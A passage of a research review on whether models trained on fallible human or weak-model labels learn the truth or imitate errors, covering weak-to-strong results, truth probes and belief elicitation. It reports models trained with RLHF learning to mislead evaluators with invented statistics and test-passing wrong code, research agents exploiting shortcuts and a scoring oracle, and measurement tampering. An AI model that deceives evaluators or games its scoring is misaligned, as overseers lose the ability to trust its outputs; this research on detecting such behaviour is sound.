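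In the preference task, the "correct" labels are people's choices, so a PGR of 100 percent would show that the student agreed with people, whether or not they had chosen well.

### How often students repeat mistakes

On yes-or-no questions, a simple relation connects a student's accuracy with its agreement with the teacher. Where the teacher is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where the teacher is wrong, the student is right only if it disagrees. If *w* is the teacher's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that the student repeats, then

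Accuracy − Agreement = (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*c*)

If a teacher is right 70 percent of the time and a student repeats 60 percent of the teacher's errors, the student's agreement with the teacher is 6 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The two rates are equal when the student repeats exactly half of the errors.

After plain fine-tuning, agreement between student and teacher was high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. Even with an improved training method, agreement fell below accuracy in only a few settings, so students usually repeated at least half of their teachers' errors. Agreement somewhat overstates imitation, because a student that gets a difficult question wrong for its own reasons also agrees with a teacher that got it wrong.

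When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the teacher's mistakes rather than memorizing particular answers. Stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language datasets. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by looking at the correct labels, which a developer would not have. With unlimited training data, they would expect perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

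Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. An optimistic reading is that models with more knowledge are less affected by wrong labels. Burns and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data, which would mean that the students avoided imitation mainly because the errors were hard for them to learn.

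The improved training method, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss, rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Instead of the teacher's label, the student trains toward a mixture:

Target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's label + *α* × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight on this answer, *α*, rises during training to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student predicts "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.18, so training pushes the student toward "no". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The method helps only if the student's initial prediction is better than the teacher's label. If the student already predicted a popular misconception, the method would strengthen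 it just as readily.

Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's faulty labels also unexpectedly made correct answers easier to read from the large model's activations. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy before this fine-tuning and 78 percent after it. The second figure was well above the accuracy of the model's own answers, so the probe recovered some correct answers that the model itself did not give. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82 percent.

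### Mistakes that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make imitation look less dangerous than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, whereas the student models in these experiments had no prior training in predicting a small language model's mistakes.

To test how much this matters, the researchers built artificial teachers whose errors were easier or harder to predict. In one experiment, the student was a linear probe on a model's activations, and each teacher was a probe that used only some of the same activations. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate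 than its labels. They also added random errors to a predictable teacher's labels. The student learned the systematic errors but not the random ones, and was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the random errors were added.

In one experiment on the original language tasks, the researchers made imitation trivial by ending each question with a sentence that gave away the teacher's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80 percent to 5 percent with the confidence loss, which is within the margin of error of zero.

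This result strongly supports the view that training can select imitation even when the student could give better answers. But copying a word from the prompt is much easier than working out what a mistaken person would believe, so the experiment shows the worst case. Human labels contain random slips and predictable shared misconceptions. If they affect training the way the artificial labels did, a student will correct the slips and adopt the misconceptions.

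Burns and colleagues also note that their students had probably seen people answer similar questions in pretraining. A student may therefore have surpassed its small teacher by imitating better-informed people, and a high PGR does not rule this out. A smaller experiment on photographs largely avoids this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which identified 56.6 percent of the images correctly. The student was a linear probe on a newer network that had learned from unlabeled images. The probe identified 64.2 percent correctly when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 42 percent. So a student can improve on its teacher without having seen people do the task, at least in image recognition.

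### Which errors a student inherits

The artificial teachers suggest that a student inherits the errors it can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple kind of student that learns by linear projection, meaning that it finds the closest match to its labels among the functions it can express. They split the teacher's error *e* into a part the student can represent, *Pe*, and a part it cannot, *Qe*. The mean squared errors are then

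Teacher's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

Student's error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

where *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats the teacher when *Qe*, the part it filters out, is larger than *A*.

In one example, teachers with the same average error of 5 produce one student with an error of 3 and another with an error of 6. These totals would result if *A* is 2 and the teacher's error has one component of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that cannot represent the large component ends up with 2 + 1 = 3, and one that cannot represent the small component ends up with 2 + 4 = 6. The teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how accurate its student will be.

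The same formula suggests why people could be worse teachers than small models with the same accuracy. A model trained on human text can represent human beliefs, so it can learn most of the errors those beliefs cause. This inference goes beyond the theorem, which covers linear students such as probes, not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled questions are not enough to tell whether a teacher is helping. They construct two situations in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are identical, and only the correct answers differ. Training on one of the teachers lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in the first situation but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the second. Any method that judges the teacher without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, however much other data it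 has. A few correct labels can be enough, but they have to cover the questions whose correct answers are in doubt.

Earlier theory reached a more hopeful conclusion under narrower assumptions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for numerical predictions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. For classification, its bounds depend heavily on the teacher's quality, and it recommends against training the student too long, which matches the fall in accuracy Burns and colleagues saw.

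Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether more data would eventually lead to the truth. They assume that a language model mixes several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts, and that aligning the model changes only how often it uses each one. The developer can draw on the unaligned strong model, which mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions, and on weak labels, which have their own errors. Because both sources are biased, a student trained on a combination of them does not in general approach the right answers, however much data it gets.

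A popular alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples and writes new labels. The model has to infer from the faulty examples which concept they illustrate. Suppose it infers the correct concept, "answer like an expert," 90 percent of the time and "answer like a careless student" the other 10 percent. A tenth of the new labels will then come from the wrong concept, and relabeling more questions does not reduce that share. Somerstep and colleagues describe a third procedure that does converge on the truth by inferring the components of the observed mixture of answers. They call it idealized and do not expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

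This is consistent with the finding that students usually outperform their teachers, since a student can improve on a bad teacher without ever learning to answer everything correctly. But it means that a PGR of 50 percent does not necessarily lead to one of 100 percent.

### Using the teacher only when needed

If some of a teacher's labels do harm, a student might do better training without them on questions it can already answer correctly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to estimate the probability that the student's own answer to a question is correct. If the estimate is above 80 percent, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

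Their student was Qwen-14B, and its teacher was either GPT-2 or the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. The three datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about short texts (CosmosQA). The table shows the PGR.

| Teacher | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
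| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective labels did best in every row. The confidence loss was less reliable here than in the GPT-4 experiments, and with GPT-2 as the teacher, it left the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ. But unlike the other methods, the selective method uses a classifier trained on correct labels from another dataset. The classifier learns to recognize questions on which the student matches an answer key. If the student shares a misconception with the people who wrote the key, the classifier could assign a high probability to the student knowing the answer.

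*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a much larger gain, which AI agents found with little human guidance. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. The agents' work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

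One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that separates contradictory answers and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with it. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels accordingly. Both rely on what the student already represents, an approach that follows from the optimistic reading.

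A PGR of 0.97 does not show that the problem of fallible supervisors is solved. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that returned the PGR on the test set, and keep whatever worked. No such service exists for questions that nobody can answer. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, they found that the most frequent answer was often correct, and on programming problems, they sorted solutions by which model had probably written them. Because of these shortcuts, the researchers used mathematics and programming only to test whether methods from the chat task carried over. Of the two methods they tested, one worked on both and the other failed on programming.

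They also tested the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's training system and chat data. The score on held-out data improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, since they asked it only for a one-token choice between two responses. The near-perfect result on small models has not yet carried over to the kind of model people use.

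### When people are the supervisors

Small models and people make different mistakes, so the more relevant experiments use human labels or human judgments. Canavan and colleagues cite Wang et al. (2025) as evidence that models imitate human mistakes in their training labels. According to their summary, fine-tuning on faulty human labels can even make a model less accurate than it was before, which is worse than a modest PGR, where the student still gains something from its teacher.

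Human approval can also be a misleading training signal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether this makes the model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and writing an argument for it. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the right answers. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two rewards, one from a model of how people had judged similar arguments and the other from a model of general preferences between chatbot responses.

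In the other task, the model wrote programs, and a program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, human evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less closely with human judgments (0.49).

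They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
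|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more persuasive answers, not a different mix of questions. With one reward, the readers' judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

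The evaluators' errors did not increase simply because they paid less attention. They used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most individual evaluators got worse, and the increase in errors was statistically significant in all three cases, though only just for programming (p = 0.049). In a control experiment that rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

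The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented plausible statistics, picked out misleading passages and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the earlier versions had sometimes argued for one answer and then chosen the other. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The models had never seen those tests, so they had learned something about how people check programs beyond the two tests used in the reward.

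This is good evidence that training can select answers for acceptability, but it does not show that the models represented the right answers internally and gave others. With 7 billion parameters, they may often have been unable to produce better ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a probe to look for internal signs of the errors. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did hardly better than chance on their own models. The models may not have represented their answers as wrong, or the probe may have failed to detect that they did.

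### Measurements that mislead

In all the experiments so far, the mistakes are in the training labels or the reward. Measurement-tampering benchmarks instead keep the training labels clean and put the misleading cases elsewhere. Measurement tampering means making the measurements show a good result without producing that result, as the thief in the diamond example does by hacking the camera.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) divides each dataset into two parts. The smaller, trusted part has correct labels and no tampering. The larger, untrusted part has only the measurements, which are false in some cases. A detector must identify which apparent successes are real.

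Suppose the sensors report success in 300 untrusted cases, and tampering produced 60 of those reports. A model that has learned to predict what happened rejects those 60 cases and accepts the other 240, while a model that has learned to predict the sensors accepts all 300. The two models give the same answers on the trusted cases. The 60 tampered cases are disagreement questions, with the sensors in place of the imitated human.

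Roger and colleagues give two reasons for keeping examples of tampering out of the trusted part of the data. To label such an example correctly, a developer would need a further check, such as a person looking at the data, and the method should still work when that check can be fooled too. Developers may also find it too hard to stage convincing fake successes while understanding the situation well enough to know what really happened. Roger and colleagues also left out cases in which only some measurements were false, mainly for simplicity.

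The unlabeled part does include tampering, because a developer can tolerate some of it as long as the detector learns from the failures and eventually stops them. A method can therefore look for a group of successes that differ from the trusted ones. This makes the task easier than in GENIES, where a method may not use the target examples as a group.

These benchmarks closely resemble the situation in the original argument about the two predictors, except that they use sensors instead of a person. Pretraining gives a language model far more practice at predicting people's opinions than at predicting the readings of a particular set of sensors. A method that stops a model from imitating the sensors might still not stop it from imitating people.

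### Faulty labels and clean labels

When training labels contain the human supervisor's errors, a predictor that imitates the supervisor fits them better than a truthful one does. Both fit equally well when the labels are correct and cover only easy questions, so the case for easy-to-hard generalization depends on which predictor training selects in that situation.

Repeating a teacher's errors lowers the student's loss, so a student that does this gives little evidence of what it would have learned from clean labels. The same limit applies to the models that became more convincing after RLHF, because their rewards came from judgments that were often wrong. These results are good reasons to keep faulty labels out of training, but they do not show that a model trained only on questions people can answer reliably would imitate people on harder ones.

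A student that answers truthfully after faulty training does so despite a higher loss, so if it could easily have predicted the teacher's errors, its answers are stronger evidence for the optimistic reading than the same answers after clean training. But the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments mostly could not easily predict those errors, and when the prompt enabled them to, they no longer outperformed the teacher.

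Burns and colleagues also trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, but the trained models did no better on hard puzzles than the untrained model. They measured only accuracy, which does not show whether a model that chose a wrong move was imitating weaker players or could not find the right move. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the wrong moves were the ones weaker players tend to choose.

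## Whether models hold a readable representation of truth

When a model gives a wrong answer, researchers can check its activations for signs that it represented the right one. The optimistic reading of easy-to-hard generalization assumes that the model has an internal feature that tracks truth on both easy and hard questions, and that easy examples are enough to identify this feature. The first assumption could hold without the second if the activations also contain several other features that fit the easy examples equally well.

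### How to fit a truth probe

Researchers usually start with a list of short statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer (one of the successive stages of the network's computation) and one token. Most use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.

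The simplest probe uses the same kind of direction as Mass Mean Shift, with *μ₊* and *μ₋* as the average activations of the true and false statements:

*θ* = *μ₊* − *μ₋*

For a new statement with activations *x*, the researcher subtracts the overall average *m* and measures how far the result lies along that direction:

*s* = *θ* · (*x* − *m*),  P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for an equal number of false ones. Then *θ* is (2, 1) and *m* is (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.6, 1.3) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1, so the probe gives it a 73 percent chance of being true.

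Logistic regression, the main alternative, adjusts the weights to fit the training labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that if another feature, such as the topic, partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to cancel the interference. This improves the probe's accuracy on the training statements, but its direction no longer matches the one along which the model represents truth.

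Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. A high AUROC on statements similar to the training set is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because many features can separate true from false claims about a single topic, such as cities. Testing the probe on statements that differ from the training set is more informative.

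### The first evidence

Marks and Tegmark ran such tests on the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where the models might store a statement's truth value, they took the activations for the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced them, one position at a time, with those for the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacements near the end of the sentence made the model more likely to label the statement true, so Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes there.

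In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Transfer was worse in the smallest model. The probes also generalized better when the training set included opposites, such as "larger than" together with "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on opposites makes probes rely less on features that only sometimes correlate with truth. For example, the close association between "Paris" and "France" is present both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

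They also tested whether the probes merely detect probable text. Llama-2-70B predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so the more probable negated statements of this kind tend to be false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on these statements, but truth probes trained on statements and their negations did not.

Finally, they added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as true with the same confidence as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-averages direction fitted to city statements scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while the logistic regression direction scored only 0.33. The model therefore seems to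 use something along the difference-in-averages direction when it judges statements. But a direction fitted to probable and improbable text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general, so a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model that only predicts text might develop such a feature. The paper describes a one-layer network trained on artificial text in which true statements appeared alongside other true ones and false alongside false. The network first memorized individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which helped it predict what came next. The paper also reports supporting patterns in pretrained language models. These results make a truth feature plausible, but learning to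 predict text could instead produce a feature that tracks what generally reliable writers say. Where those writers share a misconception, that feature would predict their text better than one that tracks truth.

### Alice, Bob and the wrong sums

In all these statements, the truth is also what people believe. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created cases where a model's answer differs from the truth. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. The mistake in addition problems is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 62 for 37 + 15, and reject the correct sum, 52.

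They wrote 12 datasets of this kind and fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. In each dataset, they labeled the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. Harder questions involved, for example, larger numbers in arithmetic or less populous cities in geography.

In the most demanding test, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. Alice calls a statement true exactly when it is true, so a probe can fit the training data equally well by tracking truth or by tracking what the character in the prompt would call true. On Bob's questions where the two characters disagree, a probe that tracks truth has an AUROC near 1, while one that tracks the character has an AUROC near 0. The test can therefore separate truth from what the imitated person would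 say, which Marks and Tegmark's statements can't do.

The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered, using AUROC in place of accuracy. On hard questions, their floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers, which scores 0.53, and their ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scores 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75 percent of the gap. When probes did not also have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89 percent.

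The results behind the average differ widely between datasets. The table gives some of the results for the best method when transferred from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

| Question | Bob's rule | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it lies in the eastern hemisphere | 92% |
| Is the review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
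| Is the product correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high | 88% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradicts if the second contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
| Is the difference correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high | 49% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The science questions are the most similar to the school tests in the studies of easy-to-hard generalization, and they gave one of the weakest results. For two other datasets, about capital cities and book authors, the share of the gap recovered is meaningless because the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so there was almost no gap.

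The results depended heavily on the layer probed. Early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but some probes on later layers switched to Bob's answer, as if the model first computed the true answer and then what to write. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's questions, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where a probe achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over guessing on the training distribution. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule selects the first layer with at least 0.88.

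The model's activations on Bob's prompts held more information about the truth than the transferred probes recovered. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts did almost as well as one trained in Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867. The transferred probes therefore fell short mainly because they used the wrong direction, which is a problem with the second of the two assumptions.

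Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. When they applied these probes to Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to tracking the model's actual output either. The models thus seem to represent something like both characters' answers, whoever is speaking. This is encouraging for reading the truth from a model's activations, but it doesn't show which of the two answers a given training set would select for the model to output.

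They tried one method that needs no labels for Bob. They recorded the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged any question whose pattern of scores was too unusual. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on capitals, authors and science questions, where the models' answers for Bob and Alice differed least. If it had only reacted to an unfamiliar name, it should have worked equally well on every dataset, so it probably picked up at least part of the change in behavior.

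### Mistakes installed by fine-tuning

The main weakness of the quirky models is that their mistakes came from a short, light fine-tuning. Mallen and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, on models that had already learned about cities and sums in pretraining. The result may be an accurate model with a small change added near the end, so it would be unsurprising that the middle layers still track the truth. When the researchers updated all the parameters instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76 to 69 percent. The drop is modest, but even this training was brief compared with the pretraining in which a model learns popular misconceptions.

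Bob is also the only character with false beliefs in each model, whereas text on the web has countless authors. A network has limited room to represent all their opinions at once. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that, in most contexts, a base model represents what the actress Jennifer Aniston knows.

The training labels are a subtler limit on this evidence. The probe was trained on Alice's correct answers, including answers to easy sums that Bob would get wrong, so Bob's rule alone couldn't have fitted the labels. The only ambiguity was whether the probe should track the truth or the answer of the character named in the prompt. In the original problem, the human-imitating predictor agrees with the truth on every training question, and no name in the prompt indicates when its answers will be false. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could always use such a mechanism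 and that their experiments don't focus on this case.

### Do truth directions transfer?

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives conflicting answers to whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as animals and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes can find it.

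Their most relevant result for easy-to-hard generalization is that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the simple statements generally classified MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Hase and colleagues found something similar for answers in text.

In a more practical test, Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times. Keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. Based on the published figures, the probe kept 93 percent of the right answers but also 65 percent of the wrong ones.

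Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology, reading and arithmetic. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct from the activations at its end. A probe trained on one dataset usually did much worse on the others, though three datasets of factual questions transferred well to one another. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more elaborate probe with 16 small networks.

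To explain these failures, they compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, and transfer was better between datasets with more similar directions.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the subject the same. Their easiest factual statements are claims that a city is in a particular country. The next ones add "not" or join two such claims with "and". The hardest require counting, such as checking whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. They also used equations with one, two or three operations. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

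A probe trained on single facts worked well on negations and on pairs of facts, but poorly on counting. Training on a slightly harder task didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The first probe's gain over guessing, which scores 0.5, was 22 percent of the second's, a measure analogous to the SGR. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

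### How far the three studies conflict

| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion | 9 billion |
| What the probe judges | Mostly statements and answers supplied by the researchers | The model's own answers | Statements supplied by the researchers |
| Change between training and test | Wording, format and subject | Subject and type of question | Number of steps |
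| Main measure | Whether AUROC exceeds 0.5 | AUROC and cosine similarity | AUROC and cosine similarity |

The conflict comes partly from different standards for success. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which would make the score of 0.57 on lists of five cities a success. Poulis and colleagues treat that score as a failure. Poulis and colleagues' stricter standard is more useful to a developer who wants to rely on a probe.

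The choice of layer explains more of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes on early layers classified affirmative statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 12, a direction that reverses for negated statements still explained about as much of the variation as one that doesn't. Bao and colleagues probed the same family's 8-billion-parameter model at this layer, so a later layer might have improved their results on negation.

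The probes of Azizian and colleagues have a different task. If a model believes a falsehood and repeats it, a probe that reads the model's beliefs will classify the answer as true, which counts as an error when answers are labeled by correctness. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) supports this explanation. Its probes were trained on ordinary true and false statements, and when applied to a model's own answers, they seemed to track what the model believed rather than what was correct. Their readings also predicted whether the model would retract an answer. For determining whether training selects the truthful or the human-imitating predictor, a probe that tracks belief is more useful than one that tracks correctness, because a truthful predictor is defined by what the model knows.

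Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space that Azizian and colleagues used would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so even a value of 0.3 could mean that the directions share something. This is only a rough baseline, since activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Poulis and colleagues could also make the directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular just by asking "Is the following correct?" before each statement. The model is unlikely to have one kind of truth for statements with this question and another for statements without it.

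The decline with the number of steps is harder to explain away, but not all of it is a failure of transfer. All the probes in that study read a single token before the model has written out any reasoning. When the prompt asked whether each equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on others of the same kind. The model had probably not worked out the answer by then, which left little for a probe to detect. In the counting task, by contrast, 0.82 was achievable. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length. They also didn't check how well the models themselves answered, and none of their models was trained to reason at length, as most leading models now are.

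Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest that the findings can be reconciled if models have truth directions ranging from some that work in nearly all domains to some that work in only one. They tested probes on several kinds of truth, including factual, logical, fictional and ethical truth, and on lies. Probes trained on one domain did well on most others but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even where transfer between two domains fails.

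The results of Azizian and colleagues fit this account. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets came close to the specialized probes, while one trained on six did badly on the seventh. The account also fits an earlier paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which, according to Poulis and colleagues, found that transfer improved with training on more than 40 varied datasets.

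This supports the first assumption of the optimistic reading and counts against the second. A general truth direction may well exist, but researchers often needed labels from the domain where they wanted to use it in order to find it. Developers don't have such labels for questions that nobody can answer. Variety in the easy questions should help, and it may matter more than their number.

### Stated probabilities and inferred beliefs

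Probes are unnecessary if models report what they believe. To test whether they do, researchers need a measure of belief that doesn't rely on a single answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a model's belief from many decisions, as one might judge how likely a person thinks rain is from whether they take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or accept a bet.

The study used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. It asked for 16 separate outputs on each of 500 cases of each kind: three probability judgments and 13 decisions. Some decisions came in equivalent versions. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, that missing a real case is twice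 as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet pays two to one. Someone who cares only about the expected result should act when the probability exceeds one third in all three versions.

Their statistical model assumes that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs. For a decision *j*,

log(*pⱼ* / (1 − *pⱼ*)) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

where *pⱼ* is the probability that the model acts, *αⱼ* sets how readily it does so, and *βⱼ*, which must be positive, sets how strongly the decision depends on the belief. When the model states a probability, the formula assumes that the answer varies around *z*. If a language model's answers were incoherent, no single number could predict them.

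Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, *z*, from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, they correctly predicted which of two random cases would get the higher answer about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power, above guessing, of all the other outputs together. For example, if the other outputs together ranked 90 percent of pairs correctly, the stated probability would rank at least 86 percent correctly.

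Weaker models were also less consistent across equivalent decisions. They often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

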